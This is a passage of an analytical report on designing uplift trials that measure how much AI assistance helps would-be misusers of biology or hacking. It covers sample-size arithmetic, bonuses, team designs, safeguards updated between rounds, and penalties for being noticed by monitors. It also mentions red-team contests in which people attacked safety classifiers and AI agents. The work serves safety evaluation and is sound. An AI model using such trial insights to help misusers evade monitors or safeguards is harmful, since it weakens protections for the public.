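|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | 5% | 7% | 2 | 1.4 |
| Hourly pay plus bonus | 15% | 30% | 15 | 2.0 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gap, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

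people. Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates without and with AI, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With 15% and 30%, this is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1275+0.2100)}{0.0225} \approx 118$$

To test whether the bonus changed the effect of AI, researchers have to compare the two gaps, 15 points and 2 points. All four success rates are uncertain, so all four contribute to the top of the fraction, while the bottom is the square of the 13-point difference:

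$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475+0.0651+0.1275+0.2100)}{0.0169} \approx 210$$

The next table adds two further questions that researchers might ask.

| Question | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI help people who are offered the bonus? | 118 | 236 |
| Does the bonus change the uplift in percentage points? | 210 | 840 |
| Does AI help people on hourly pay? | 2,210 | 4,420 |
| Does the bonus change the uplift as a ratio? | 2,490 | 9,960 |

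A study with 55 people per arm, the median size that Paskov and colleagues found, would have only about a 48% chance of detecting even the large gap.

With 118 people in each of the four groups, researchers would probably find a significant effect of AI among people offered the bonus and none among people on hourly pay. Those two results could differ by chance, so they wouldn't show that the bonus made the difference. Researchers would need to test directly whether AI's effect differs between the two pay schemes, and that test would find a significant difference only about 56% of the time.

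A developer who mainly wants to know what a motivated person gains could offer everyone the bonus and recruit 236 people. That trial would not show how much effort mattered, or whether a larger bonus would raise the uplift further. Testing several bonus sizes could show whether the uplift levels off, but would need still more people.

With 210 people per group, about 95 of those offered the bonus would succeed, so the $2,000 bonuses would add about $190,000 to the trial's cost.

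A bonus also tempts people in the control arm to use AI secretly. Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, scheduling the two arms at different times, and offering an amnesty at the end in which people can admit to cheating without penalty. Paskov and colleagues describe the amnesty as a way to identify data to exclude. In a trial about effort, excluding those data would be a mistake, because the people who cheated for a bonus are probably among the most motivated in the control arm. It would be better to keep their data and use the admissions to correct the estimate, as researchers would for people in the AI arm who never opened the assistant.

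### Finding the strongest performers

A misuser who leads a group can choose who does the work. Researchers can imitate this by testing all the applicants and randomising only the best. In an invented example, AI raises success from 5% to 10% among all applicants, and from 20% to 36% among the best fifth. A trial of all applicants would need about 432 people per arm to detect the effect, while a trial of the best fifth would need about 120. To find those 240 people, the researchers would have to test 1,200, so the saving depends on a short test that predicts performance well.

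Organisers of red-team exercises already select people this way. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a public exercise in late 2024 with an online qualifying round open to any adult US resident, in which 457 people enrolled. For its first test of safety classifiers, Anthropic used its model Claude 3 Opus to grade applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers.

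Anthropic invited 405 people, but only 183 actively participated, so a written application seems to be a poor guide to how hard someone will work. Selecting for ethics is sensible when a company lets strangers attack its product, but it also removes the applicants who most resemble misusers.

The most capable people may not apply. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a hacking contest whose organisers invited nine start-ups that specialise in offensive AI. None accepted, although another such start-up and three individuals asked to join uninvited. The organisers suspected that the invited firms had other ways of proving themselves to customers. Clymer and colleagues assume that a developer would recruit its red team from both contractors and a public bounty programme, which would at least reach people with different reasons for taking part.

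Researchers also have to decide which ability to test. People who do best without AI may have the least to gain from it, while someone with average knowledge who is very good at questioning a chatbot could gain a lot. A test on an unrelated task with AI help would identify people like this. Giving the test to everyone before randomisation would avoid favouring either arm.

Alternatively, researchers can randomise everybody and then compare the best results in each arm. This needs no test that predicts ability, and it reflects how a group could try many people and keep the best plan. The arms have to stay the same size, though. An arm that loses 20 of its 100 people at random will tend to have a lower top score even if AI has no effect, because the expected best of 100 normally distributed scores is 2.51 standard deviations above the average and the expected best of 80 is 2.43.

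A single best score also varies a lot from trial to trial. With 20 people per arm and no effect of AI, the gap between the arms' best scores has a standard deviation of about 0.74, compared with 0.32 for the gap between their averages. Researchers can reduce this variation by recruiting more people or by comparing the average of the top tenth in each arm.

Comparing the best results in each arm shows what a group gains from AI, but not what AI does for the group's most capable member, because the best person in the AI arm may be someone who would have done badly without it. Screening participants for skill before randomisation shows the effect on people who were already strong.

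### Teams instead of individuals

Most trials have participants work separately. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* explains that its researchers did so because they had a lone attacker in mind, and that a study of groups would need a different design. For organised attackers, Zhang suggests tests that run over many sessions and let participants divide the work.

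In such a trial, researchers assign whole teams to an arm and record one result for each team. If the success rates were again 15% and 30%, they would still need 118 teams per arm. With five people per team, they would need 1,180 people across both arms, compared with 236 in the trial of individuals.

The 2024 exercise on planning biological attacks had only four to six teams in each arm, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. The researchers who ran it scored the teams' plans on a scale, which gives more information than a yes-or-no result. With five teams per arm and a yes-or-no result, a difference would be statistically significant only if at least four more teams succeeded in one arm than in the other.

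A trial could also vary team size, which might show, for example, that one person with AI does about as well as five people without it. That would matter a great deal to a misuser who fears an accomplice will talk, but an ordinary trial comparing only individuals would not show it.

Teams of strangers may work together less well than groups whose members have known each other for years. Recruiting friends would be more realistic, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people who know each other may help one another in ways the study does not allow. In a trial of teams, researchers would want people to share information within a team but have to stop them from sharing it between teams.

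### Safeguards that change between rounds

A trial can let both the participants and the developer adapt by running in rounds. After each round, the developer updates the safeguards to block whatever got past them, and the same participants try again. To measure the effect of the updates, researchers need three arms: one without AI, one whose model keeps its original safeguards, and one whose model receives the updates. If participants get more help from the model each round under the original safeguards but not under the updated ones, the updates are offsetting what participants learn.

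Paskov and colleagues explain when researchers can change the model mid-study, which would normally be a flaw. The comparison between the arms is still fair if everyone's version changes together, but it then measures the effect of access to a changing system over that period. If people in the same arm have different versions at the same time, the trial no longer has a single treatment to evaluate. Researchers therefore have to schedule the updates and need the developer to guarantee that nothing else changes. Interviewees said they often cannot see which version of a model they are using.

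An existing contest shows that testing in rounds is practical. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held in four weekly waves in March and April 2025. People from around the world attacked AI agents for a share of $171,800 and received immediate feedback on each attempt. The tasks and the agents' abilities changed each week. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 model late and warned that this may have raised its measured failure rate. One possible reason is that the attackers had already practised on other models for weeks. If so, testing a safeguard only on newcomers would overstate its strength.

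Timing would be harder to reproduce. A developer may take weeks to notice a new technique on a live product, while trial staff would look for one every day.

### A penalty for being noticed

Researchers could add some of the pressure of secrecy by having staff play the part of a company's monitors or the police. The staff would see only the records that real monitors would see, and a participant whom they identified would lose the bonus. Suppose that participants can work in either of two ways:

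| Way of working | Finishes the task | Noticed by staff | Finishes without being noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 60% | 12% |
| Careful | 20% | 10% | 18% |

*The last column assumes that success and being noticed are independent.*

If the bonus depends only on finishing, participants should work fast, and 30% will succeed. If they also have to avoid being noticed, they should work carefully, and 20% will succeed. The design would show whether having to be careful lowers success more for people with AI than for people without it, for instance because they ask fewer questions.

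The trial's result would depend on how good the monitors were, as it does in cybersecurity tests with active defenders. Researchers might also have to keep part of the result secret, because a list of the behaviour that monitors missed would help misusers. Losing a bonus is a very mild punishment. It might change how participants work, but the trial could not show whether the prospect of prison would stop them from trying.

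### Recording partial progress

Researchers can learn from how far participants get in a task even when almost nobody finishes it. The Los Alamos researchers recommend dividing the task into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the one before. Each person then provides a result for every segment, which can show where AI helped.

Testing each segment of a task separately can greatly reduce the number of people a trial needs. The hourly-pay groups above have success rates of 5% without AI and 7% with it. If their task has four equally hard, independent segments, a person has about a 47% chance of passing each segment without AI and about a 51% chance with it. Detecting this gap takes about 2,270 segment attempts per arm. That requires about 570 people per arm if each person attempts all four segments, compared with 2,210 if each person makes one attempt at the whole task.

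People who pass one segment will tend to pass others, so the reduction in sample size would be smaller than calculated. If the correlation between one person's results on different segments were 0.3, the trial would need about 1,080 people per arm. The calculation also assumes that AI helps equally with every segment, but in RAND's hacking trial it helped novices mostly at the start.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests bonuses for reaching particular milestones, which would give participants a reason to continue after they had lost hope of finishing. Zhang proposes giving participants the steps that the attacker being studied would already know, so that they do not fail at something the attacker could do without AI.

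Testing a task in segments leaves out the work of joining the steps together. A participant who starts each segment with good materials avoids the consequences of earlier mistakes, which a real misuser would face.

The Los Alamos researchers also suggest making a task harder by limiting time, leaving out ingredients or mislabelling samples, so that people without AI struggle to find the problem. This might prevent a task from being too easy, but if researchers choose an obstacle because people without AI find it hard to diagnose, they will probably measure a larger uplift than they would with the obstacles a misuser usually meets.

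### Three proposals for uplift studies

Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to have at least three conditions: people without AI, people with AI, and the AI system working alone. The last of these needs no participants and shows whether people add anything to what the system can do by itself. The paper measures this with a second ratio,

$$S = \frac{\text{people with AI}}{\max(\text{people without AI},\ \text{AI alone})}$$

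On the molecular biology questions described earlier, novices using the models scored about half as high as the models alone, so $S$ was about 0.5. A misuser who had learned to submit the model's answers unchanged would have scored about twice as high as the novices. Testing the AI alone is therefore an easy way to estimate how much a more skilled user might gain on written work. It is much less useful for laboratory work, which a chatbot cannot do.

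To detect a rise in the success rate from 15% to 30%, a trial needs 118 people per arm for an 80% chance of detection, or 195 for the 95% chance they recommend. The choice of the smallest uplift worth detecting affects the sample size more. If 15% succeed without AI, their example of a ratio of five means 75% succeed with it. A trial needs only about 12 people per arm to detect so large an effect, but a trial of that size would usually miss a doubling.

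When a study finds no significant effect, one recommendation is to run an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any uplift above a limit set in advance. The burden of proof then falls on those who claim the model is safe.

An equivalence test can still give false reassurance about a determined misuser. Suppose a developer treats any uplift below 5 percentage points as harmless and runs a trial with hourly pay, where the true uplift is 2 points. With about 775 people per arm, the test has an 80% chance of showing that the uplift is below 5 points. This is correct for people on hourly pay, but in the invented example the uplift was 15 points for people offered a bonus.

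Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, using a formula based on earlier trials, because a new trial for each model would take too long. Any error from unmotivated volunteers in the earlier trials would carry over into the predictions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers what developers disclose about their tests and explicitly excludes the quality of those tests. It lists 28 criteria, written after consultation with 23 experts. Under these criteria, developers should report which results would rule a danger in or out, whether they decided this before running the tests, and how long their safety teams had to interpret the findings before release. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies.

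The appendix advises training both arms to use AI, because training only the AI arm might also teach that arm some biology. It also warns that employees of AI companies may be more technically skilled than many attackers. It notes that incentives may dramatically affect performance, yet its recommendations on what to publish about an uplift study do not mention pay. Without that information, readers cannot judge how much reason participants had to try hard.

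Zhang proposes that developers describe the threat actor before they design the test, much as medical researchers register a trial before they see the results. Developers would rate the actor on the six attributes mentioned earlier, which have 29 levels in all. An outside body would check that the tests matched the description and publish both in a registry. Readers could then see which kinds of attacker nobody had studied.

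Zhang bases some of the levels on data about real attackers. Among 272 terrorism cases in the United States with usable information about timing, a quarter took no more than 20 days to plan, half took no more than 95 days, and a quarter took more than 285 days. More than half of those plots therefore took longer than the biology trial, which lasted eight weeks, and RAND's hacking trial lasted eight hours. The figures are only a rough guide to how long a biological or computer attack would take, because they cover many kinds of plot and the other four-fifths of the cases in the data set had no usable timing. Trials may be able to match attackers' budgets more easily than their planning time, since nearly all of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe cost less than $50,000.

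Two people might fill in a profile differently even when it is fixed in advance. In one of Zhang's examples, a radicalised graduate researcher has little experience of AI beyond ordinary consumer products, which fits the lowest level of technical sophistication, but Zhang places him at the second level, which describes people who run their own models. A registry would reveal such disagreements.

The table compares the three proposals with the ways in which a misuser departs from a trial participant.

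| What a misuser does | Vaccaro and colleagues | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses how hard to try | Suggest varying training and tools, but not pay | Advises pay that matches the threat | Fixes money and time, but not commitment |
| Picks the best people | Allow groups, but compare average performance | Asks who took part and how researchers recruited them | Fixes the size and structure of the group |
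| Tries again after failing | Suggest repeated sessions | Asks developers to state limits such as short timescales | Fixes the time available |
| Adapts to safeguards | Use the system as released, with variations where possible | Asks whether safeguards were on | Fixes the actor's skill in modifying models |
| Has to avoid being caught | Score detectability when choosing a stand-in task | Gives no specific advice | Has no attribute for it |

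Zhang's profile does the most to define whom a trial is about, and Vaccaro and colleagues do the most to make its statistics reliable. None of the three would require participants to hide what they are doing, and a developer could follow all three and still test only volunteers on hourly pay. The crossed design with a bonus would fill that gap at a cost a large company could afford.

### What ethics, law and secrecy rule out

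Ethics boards limit pay and require researchers to let participants withdraw at any time. Tasks must be harmless even when a beginner makes a mistake, so laboratory studies use safe substitutes and have staff watch every participant. The Los Alamos paper notes that research in the United States without federal funding may not need a formal review, but recommends one anyway. A company that skipped the review could offer larger bonuses, but outsiders would find its results harder to trust.

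The law also limits trial designs. Researchers cannot pay someone to commit a crime, or let volunteers order dangerous materials to see whether a supplier notices. They can take away a bonus but cannot threaten anyone with arrest. If a participant turned out to be planning a real attack, staff would have to intervene, which would end the most informative case in the study.

Secrecy makes the remaining evidence harder to check. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, for commercial or security reasons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that such institutes review plans privately before researchers collect data. Either arrangement would let someone outside the company check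 how long participants worked and what they were paid.

Researchers can pay, train and screen volunteers and put them into teams, but the volunteers have not decided on their own to hurt anyone. They have also agreed to be watched, which a misuser who cared about secrecy would refuse. Recruiting 10,000 volunteers instead of 200 would give a more precise estimate for people who agree to be watched, but the sample would still include no one who refuses.
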